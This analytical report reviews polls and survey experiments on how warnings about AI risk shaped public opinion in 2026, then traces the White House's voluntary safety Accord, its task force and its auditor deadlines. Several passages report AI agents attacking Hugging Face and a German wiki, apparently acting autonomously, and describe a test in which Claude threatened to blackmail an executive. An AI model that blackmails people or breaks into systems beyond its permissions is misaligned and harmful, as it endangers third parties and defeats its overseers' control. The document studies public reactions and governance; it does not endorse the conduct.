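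A switch like this can create an apparent rise on its own. Suppose that 45% of registered voters and 30% of other adult citizens call AI's risks very serious, and that a quarter of adult citizens aren't registered. A poll of all adult citizens would show 41% and a poll of registered voters 45%, even if nobody had changed their mind. If unregistered citizens are more worried than registered voters, the switch would instead hide part of a real rise. YouGov can avoid the problem by recalculating its earlier results for registered voters only, but readers comparing the published totals can't.

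Answer options matter just as much. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 adult citizens about AI's effects on society, and 32% said they would be very or somewhat positive. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that only 16% expected positive effects and 47% expected negative ones. But the positive answers in March were "entirely" and "mostly" positive, which are harder to choose, and 27% picked a new middle option, "equally positive and negative". Some people who would have given a positive answer in August probably chose the middle option in March because it described their view better.

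Quinnipiac and YouGov could also both be right about September. Quinnipiac asks people to choose between more harm and more good, so it registers a change only when someone switches answers. A person who thought in March that AI would do slightly more harm than good, and by September thought it might be a disaster, would give the same answer twice. That person could still rate the risks as more serious on YouGov's question. The Quinnipiac question is also about respondents' own daily lives, which the incidents may not have affected, since hardly any respondents had dealings with Hugging Face or a German wiki.

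### The trend before the warnings

Americans had been growing more worried about AI for years, though not steadily. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series. Pew questioned 3,488 adults for the latest survey on June 22–28, about three weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

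| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that period ChatGPT reached a mass audience and the heads of the leading companies signed their one-sentence statement on extinction, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Since then the total has stayed between 50% and 52%. With 3,488 people in each poll, even the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points for a change between polls, so the differences since 2023 could all be noise.

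Overall concern held steady from 2023 to 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Other series kept rising after 2023. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of that rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm still rose from about 54% to 62%. That increase is well outside the margin of error, and it came before any of the summer's incidents.

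YouGov found a similar shift in views of AI's effect on society as a whole. In December 2024, 34% expected the effect to be negative, and a few months later 40% did. YouGov was still reporting an increase in June 2025. In a longer series of polls, Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential and one about its risks, such as job loss and data abuse. About 33% chose the statement about risks in 2020, and 49% did in 2026.

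But answers to some questions about AI barely changed. When YouGov (2024) asked people to select words that described their feelings about AI, 54% chose "cautious", 49% "concerned" and 40% "skeptical". From March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) gave a similar list to 1,099 adult citizens, and 54%, 47% and 38% chose those words. People apparently came to expect worse effects from AI without describing their feelings about it any differently.

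This history makes Quinnipiac's September result more surprising. The share of people expecting harm had risen by a percentage point a month for almost a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 61% by September. Instead, it stopped rising during the months when the news about AI was worst. Perhaps most people who could easily be convinced that AI would harm their daily lives already were by March.

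### Fear of extinction

The warnings were mostly about losing control of AI, so poll questions about that are the best place to look for their effect. But pollsters had rarely asked those questions shortly before the summer. Quinnipiac's March release has no question about human survival to compare with the 73% who were concerned in September.

Over a longer period, from 2023 to mid-September 2026, YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose by 19 points, while the share of concerned conservatives hardly changed. If each poll included about 250 liberals, the margin of error for the change is around 11 points after allowing for weighting, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. In The Economist/YouGov poll of September 11–14, 26% of registered voters described themselves as liberal. If liberals made up about that share of the sample, their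 shift alone would have added about five points to the national figure.

The two readings are three years apart, so much of the rise could have come before 2026. Conservatives were no more concerned than in 2023, though they lived through the same incidents and many must have heard the same executives, which counts against the idea that warnings simply raise concern. Two readings aren't enough to distinguish between the possible explanations. Liberals may have come to associate AI with Trump and with billionaires they dislike, or the warnings may have raised fear among conservatives and the president's dismissals brought it back down.

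It is plausible that fear of extinction changed in 2026 while expectations about daily life did not, but the repeated polls don't establish it. The difference would make psychological sense, because people can judge what AI does for them day to day from their own experience, and a news story about agents on a stranger's server gives them little reason to revise that judgment. They have no experience of extinction to go on, so they depend more on what others tell them.

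### Britain

British opinion of AI had been worsening for some time before the warnings of that week in September, although the headline of YouGov's response to them, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that the warnings had increased worry. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 29% of Britons were excited by products and services using AI, down eight points from 2025. The share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Ipsos suggests that people may have been disappointed by AI that did not live up to the hype, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it is too powerful.

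Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity was also high before the warnings. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75% were very or somewhat concerned about this. Most people whom Coxon might have alarmed were therefore probably already concerned, but many could have become more so, since only 29% were very concerned. YouGov's daily question on September 10 can't show whether concern had risen since December, because it asked something different: whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic" prospect.

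### Other explanations for a rise

Navigator's two polls on regulation were ten months apart, and a great deal besides the warnings happened in that time.

Fear for jobs is the most obvious alternative explanation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center found a rise from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is losing work to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry could want more regulation without having heard of any rogue-AI incident. But most of the rise in job fears seems to have come earlier. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63% expected fewer jobs.

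In Navigator's results, 49% of people who were uneasy about their finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. A few bad months for household budgets could therefore have raised anxiety about AI by themselves, though worry about AI may also make people gloomier about the economy.

Many people encounter data centers as a building site or a higher electricity bill. In the UMass Poll, 65% opposed having one in their community and 11% were in favor. Opposition was also 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll. Although the wording differed, this suggests that the opposition predated the warnings. Navigator's question did not specify what kind of regulation people wanted, so those who wanted limits on data centers would also have counted as supporting regulation.

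The midterm campaign made these issues more prominent. Data centers featured in major races, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the election, included AI among seven issues on which voters compared the parties. Candidates who talk about AI tell voters that it is a political problem, whatever AI executives say. The campaign may also explain the rise in the UMass Poll, because a question about Trump's handling of AI partly measures what people think of Trump. In Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of voters disapproved of the president's overall performance, matching the highest figure it had ever recorded. UMass published its results only six days after Coxon resigned, so many respondents may have answered before the resignation.

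General pessimism can't explain a rise in concern between late July and late September, while the warnings were in the news, because it hardly changed. AP-NORC (2026) found that 72% of adults thought the country was heading in the wrong direction in late July (1,165 people) and 73% in late September (2,140 people). Pessimism may have contributed to the earlier rise in concern, since the "wrong direction" figure grew from 62% in April 2025, when Quinnipiac began its series on daily life, to 72% in April 2026.

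Even if the warnings alone changed opinion, it would still be unclear which ones did. The wiki story, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came within nine days, and the Economist/YouGov poll of September 11–14 began before the essay and ended after it. To separate the three events, a pollster would have needed a large new sample every few days. With a design effect of 1.67, each poll needs about 3,600 people to bring the margin of error for a change between polls down to three points. Even then, two such polls would detect a true rise of three points only about half the time.

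The events were also connected. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for writing the essay, and reporters covered Coxon's resignation in the context of the incidents. The same resignation statement might have had far less effect in a quiet month. Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to see a warning or not.

### Whether the rise lasted

News sometimes changes opinion only briefly. American support for stricter gun laws, for example, has often risen after a mass shooting and then gradually fallen. A rise in concern about AI that lasted two weeks would matter much less to politicians than one that lasted into the spring.

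The clearest sign in the repeated polls that opinion changed in early autumn comes from Navigator Research, which asked people several times to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. It rose four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two. The continued rise into October means this wasn't just one week of alarm. The increase was also the largest for any issue that Navigator tested in 2026.

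It measures salience, though, not belief. People who had feared AI for years may have moved it up their list because it was in the news, and others may have added it because of a nearby data center. A list of five can also include issues that matter only moderately to people. Inflation and the cost of living was at 61%, nearly three times as high as AI.

There is less evidence from after early October. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in late October that people still had concerns, particularly about privacy and trust, but that about half used AI every week. Privacy was a common worry long before anyone at Anthropic resigned, so this finding is weak evidence about whether fear of losing control lasted.

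In the United States, YouGov asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) on November 5, two days after the midterm election. The timing is useful because the campaign was over but the warnings were only two months old. If pessimism came mainly from candidates and their advertisements, it should have begun to fade by then or soon after. A fair test needs a poll with the same answer options from just before the warnings, but the nearest one described here, from March, predates the incidents by four months.

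## Survey experiments on messages about AI risk

A survey experiment avoids the timing problem that makes repeated polls hard to interpret. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions within the same few days. All the groups are exposed to the same news, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the messages.

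*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of these experiments, run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't change the hypotheses to fit the results.

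The researchers wanted to test a common complaint, that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes them calling narratives about existential risk "not constructive". Lennard criticized technology executives on similar grounds in 2026. If the complaint is right about ordinary readers, people who have just read about extinction should care less about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

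### One experiment, step by step

In the third experiment, the 4,800 participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductory texts on a single topic, which was either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

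Some participants already feared AI, and others had hardly thought about it. Random assignment spreads these differences about evenly across the groups, including differences that nobody measured. The groups should therefore have had nearly the same average opinions before anyone read a headline, so the control group's answers show roughly what the others would have said without reading one. Comparing people who had heard about Coxon's resignation with people who hadn't would be much less reliable, because the first group probably already followed AI news more closely.

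After reading, everyone rated how capable AI is of causing existential harm, immediate harm and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The estimate is a subtraction:

effect = average rating in the headline group − average rating in the control group

On a scale from 1 to 5, the group that read about existential threats rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.25 points higher than the control group did. The margin of error for a difference between two averages is

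1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings are spread around the average. With 1,200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.25, which fits the published results, each term is 1.25² / 1,200, or about 0.0013. The square root of their sum is about 0.051, and 1.96 times that is 0.10. The true effect therefore plausibly lies between 0.15 and 0.35 points.

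An effect of 0.25 equals the average change if one reader in four moved up one step and nobody else changed. That is modest for five alarming headlines in a row, but too large to be due to chance.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

The table shows how much higher or lower the group that read about existential threats rated each item than the control group did. If the distraction claim is correct, the values in the last three rows should be negative.

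| What people rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only one of the six results for immediate harm is negative. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, a few of which would probably pass by chance, so they made the test stricter. The fall of 0.42 then narrowly missed the threshold, but the increases in the first row and the 0.18 below them passed.

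The third experiment found a small rise on the question that had shown the fall of 0.42 points. The margin of error for that rise is about 0.3 points (calculated from the published P-value), so a fall of more than 0.2 is unlikely in that experiment. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect, but they can't rule out a slight one on this measure.

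The rise of 0.18 suggests that warnings about one kind of harm may even make people more wary of others. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this view and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

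The more careful version is better because the experiments tested readers, while many critics are at least as worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can give every risk the highest rating, but a legislature that spends time on extinction has less left for discrimination.

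*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weaknesses in the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. One version holds that such talk creates hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The paper responds that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and that more investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to harm. It does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. Surveys of the public can't settle whether institutions are being distracted, so researchers would have to look at what newspapers print, what funders pay for and what legislators spend their time on.

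### Changing the message and the messenger

Hoes and Gilardi used short headlines, while Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages to read. They ran the experiment between January and May 2026 and analyzed answers from 815 people in five groups, who were surveyed before and after reading. One group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three real texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of AI's dangers, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

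After the Doomsday group read the packet, their average view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Among people who read neutral texts about language models, the two measures rose slightly, by 0.13 and 0.22. The difference between the groups' changes was about half a point on both questions.

The Doomsday packet may have raised fear of losing control of AI by about 0.2, but this appears only in comparison with the group that read neutral texts about language models. Hou and colleagues used different statements about this danger before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. One of them claimed that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell by 0.14 in the Doomsday group and by about 0.35 in the neutral group.

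Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3 of 100 from the Doomsday group but 63 of 400 from the groups with neutral texts about language models. The groups being compared may therefore have differed in how carefully people read or how much they cared about the subject. It is also impossible to tell which of the three articles had the effect.

The study mainly tested the effect of anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were human. Some groups read that nobody understands how language models "think", while others read about the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. This is only weak evidence against the fear that words like "rogue" mislead the public, because the texts were neutral explanations of the technology and none described agents breaking into anything.

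Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 American adults to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text described AI as either good or bad for the environment and attributed this view to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. Negative texts lowered the rating by similar amounts whether they came from a scientist (28 points) or a journalist (30 points).

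However, the scientist and the journalist in this experiment were both outsiders with nothing obvious to gain. The result is little evidence of whether people would react differently to a chief executive and an employee who had just quit. Polls have found that people trust independent experts much more than AI companies, so reactions to those two speakers could differ considerably more.

Opinions about policy changed less than beliefs did. The negative texts lowered the rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points overall, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. People may already have wanted regulation for other reasons, or doubted that it would work. The negative texts also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although they were only about energy and emissions. This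 is further evidence that worrying about one harm from AI tends to make people more worried about others, not less.

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found the same gap between beliefs and policy views. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Participants read a forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast, according to ScienceBlog. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining programs or a universal basic income. This suggests that telling the public human-level AI is coming soon won't be enough to create demand for new laws.

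| Experiment | People | What varied | Main effects | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, United States and Britain | Headlines about extinction, immediate harms or benefits | Capability to cause existential harm up 0.25–0.28 (scale 1–5); no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues | 815, United States | Doomsday texts, or neutral texts with and without human-like language | Doomsday texts: views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing about half a step worse (five-step scales) | None reported |
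| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142, United States | Good or bad news about AI and the environment, from a scientist or a journalist | Bad news: environmental rating down 29, support for regulation up 5 (scales from −100 to 100); speaker hardly mattered | Yes |
| Menon and Zhang, as reported by UC Merced | 2,440, United States | Forecast date for human-level AI | Slightly more anxiety about jobs; policy views nearly unchanged | Not stated |

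### Tests without a control group

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each round, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. They conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

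The method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. A message about extinction could come last and still make people more concerned, as such messages did in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. People may also have found the messages about jobs compelling because they already agreed with them. The ranking is useful to a campaigner who can use only one message, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction don't work.

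The consultancy Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 that covered the attack on Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that starts with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then describes the attack, and ends with possible catastrophes. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which moments they like or dislike. The test can't show what they would have thought without hearing about the attack, and a few focus groups can't represent the country.

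A survey at Harvard found a much larger change than any of the experiments did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

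Such a large rise probably wasn't due to chance, but the attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than the general public. Some may have given a higher number the second time because they could guess what the organizers hoped to find. If more people had applied than could fit, the organizers could have admitted them by lottery and surveyed the rest as a control group.

### Why real warnings may have different effects

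Participants in a survey experiment are paid to read the message, while most people scroll past most of the news. If a warning raises a rating by 0.25 points among people who read it, but only 30% of the public reads it, the public's average rating rises by less than 0.08 points. But someone who followed the news in September 2026 saw the same warning many times and probably heard friends discuss it, which could have more effect than reading five headlines once.

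*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that an effect measured in a survey may shrink a great deal outside it. In a survey experiment with 1,406 people, a single conversation with an AI chatbot about universal basic income moved opinions 0.36 standard deviations away from the participants' original side. That is somewhat more than the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, which is about 0.2 standard deviations under the assumption used above. But arguments on the same subject had little effect when an AI assistant slipped them into people's ordinary use of it over eight weeks. This doesn't mean that Coxon's posts failed to persuade anyone, because they weren't hidden inside other conversations.

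Hou and colleagues asked their questions in the same session as the messages, so their results can't show whether any change in opinion lasted a week. Experiments on other political subjects have often found that much of an effect disappears within days or weeks. Researchers can check this by surveying the same people again, but that costs more, and some participants always drop out.

Most of these experiments also showed people only one side of the debate. In September 2026, the public heard from Amodei and Coxon, but also from Zuckerberg and a president who called the danger a hoax. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that, in a survey of about 570 people, those who read arguments for existential risk together with counterarguments lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments,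 estimates rose by 1.3% on average. If that pattern holds more widely, a warning that gets a prompt and confident reply may have no effect or even backfire.

Finally, people can tell a researcher that AI needs more regulation without being willing to do anything about it. In a preregistered experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) used a better measure, signatures on real Change.org petitions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, includes a measure of whether participants opt in to improving their skills. Signing a petition is a much smaller step than changing one's vote, but it takes a little effort, and politicians can count the signatures.

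### The missing experiment on whistleblowers

No published experiment appears to compare a message from a real AI whistleblower, or from someone who publicly resigned, with the same message from somebody else. The closest one used the Doomsday packet, which included the article about Hinton's departure, but everyone who read that article also read the two others. None of these experiments varied how many experts agreed with a warning.

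A suitable experiment would give every group except the control group the same short warning and change only the description of the speaker. One group would be given no source, one would be told that the warning came from an academic, and one that it came from the head of an AI company. Two more would be told that it came from an employee who had just resigned, and one of these would also learn that the employee had given up a lot of money to leave. The control group would read something unrelated. To avoid deceiving participants, researchers would need a warning that real people in each of these positions have said or signed. It would be better not to use Coxon, because many participants would already have an opinion.

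The experiment would have to be large, because differences between speakers are likely to be smaller than the difference between a warning and no warning. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it. For a difference of 0.1, that is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 9,400 in all. This is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together.

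Researchers could also show a random half of each group a reply from the company. Two weeks later, they could ask everyone the questions again and invite them to write to their representative. If costly warnings are more believable, then of the two groups who read about the employee, the one that learned about the money should be more convinced. A sacrifice may prove only that the employee is sincere, so the survey should ask separately whether the employee is honest and whether AI is dangerous.

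## How the White House responded from September to December 2026

President Trump at first dismissed the September warnings. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29, Trump signed a safety agreement with Amodei and five other technology executives at the White House. A task force followed in October, and in December the companies accepted deadlines for hiring outside auditors. None of these steps created a new legal duty for AI companies to make their models safe.

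### Policy before the Accord

The administration had settled its position on AI well before September. In its June *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House took credit for eliminating the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and for a plan to remove "onerous regulations". It had also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in the AGORA database of policy documents.

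The government did, however, draw up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, to support an executive order of June 2. It did not publish the text. On September 9, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release it. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to such models. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping the commitments they made under the framework.

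### What the companies signed

Trump posted the September 29 agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. The signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company some reports name as xAI and others as SpaceX. No one from Microsoft or Amazon, which also build AI models, signed.

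Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
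2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to one clause, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

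The Accord's design closely resembles how American public companies check their financial reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must maintain and assess internal controls, outside auditors examine the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditors. But the act also created a board to set standards for auditors, inspect them and punish them, and executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison. The Accord has similar layers of checking but no such board or penalties. AI auditors also lack established standards comparable to those in accounting, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the same company had passed.

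None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI, although a slower pace was Amodei's main request. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed anyway but told reporters the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

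Press accounts also differ on what comes next. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Duball's account fits the record better, since the clause about future laws allows for legislation but doesn't commit anyone to proposing it.

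### A new name and a task force

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He asked Congress to write the term into law, according to Basu. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order doesn't change the legal definition of AI.

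The order seems to have been meant more to celebrate AI than to respond to people's fears. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it under the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence". The order may also make public opinion on AI harder to measure. Coxon and many others use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but a federal document about Super Intelligence could now concern a chatbot that answers questions about passports. If pollsters use the word without defining it, some respondents may answer about one meaning and some about the other.

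On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to cooperate with Beijing, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The last step of Amodei's plan was to try to establish that kind of cooperation.

Two days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. Announcing the task force doesn't give it the power to fine or license companies, which has to come from a law.

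### Guardrails, regulation and chips

In early November, Reuters reported that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These two statements are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary promises by companies. Nearly everyone in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted guardrails, but the word is vague enough that Trump can agree with them without supporting any law. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, by contrast, "regulatory guardrails" meant legal requirements.

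A binding rule on AI took effect on the day of the speech to foreign leaders. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been getting around limits on chip exports by using American chips in data centers outside China. The Commerce Department enforces export controls, and willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

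The rule governs who may use the chips, but it doesn't stop a licensed company from training a dangerous model on them. Still, officials were willing to write a detailed rule for the AI industry, with severe penalties, to hold back China. Their objection to safety regulation therefore can't be that the technology moves too fast for any binding rule to work.

### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Semafor first published the deadlines, citing an administration official, and that the White House posted them on X that evening. By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027,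 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards, although they would then be partly checking their own work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

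The effect of the deadlines depends on the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had teams working on model safety years before the Accord, and outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic by November. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it may have more to build.

### Whom each step binds

Three questions separate a binding rule from a promise: whom it binds, who can enforce it, and what happens if someone breaks it.

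| Date (2026) | Step | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, by their own promise | Nobody named | No stated consequence |
| September 29 | Order to use the term "Super Intelligence" | Federal agencies | The president | At most, discipline within the government |
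| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | No company | Nobody | Nothing |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| November 19 | "We oppose any form of robust regulation" | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| November 19 | License rule for advanced AI chips | Companies that supply or use the chips under the rule | Commerce Department | Fines, loss of export rights, prison |
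| December 3 | Deadlines for safety teams, auditors and standards | Six companies, by their own promise | Nobody named | No penalty |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The only binding document Trump signed on September 29 was about vocabulary. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing the December deadlines.

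A promise can gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. In principle, it could treat broken safety promises the same way. Proving that a company lacked "robust internal controls" would be difficult because nobody has defined the term. Proving that a company missed a deadline for hiring an auditor would be much easier, although the commission would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

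The White House has given little sign that it wants this. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, and Duball noticed that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. But Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting.

Older laws also still apply, whatever the companies signed. Duball reports that a nonprofit legal group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in California over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted autonomously. If a court agrees, the companies will have a stronger reason to contain their agents than the Accord gives them.

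### The case for a voluntary accord

The administration can fairly say it acted quickly. The signing came 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas a bill in Congress can take years and may never pass. The administration can also reasonably argue for flexibility. Researchers are still working out how to test whether a model is safe, and a law that required a particular test could force companies to keep using it after better ones became available.

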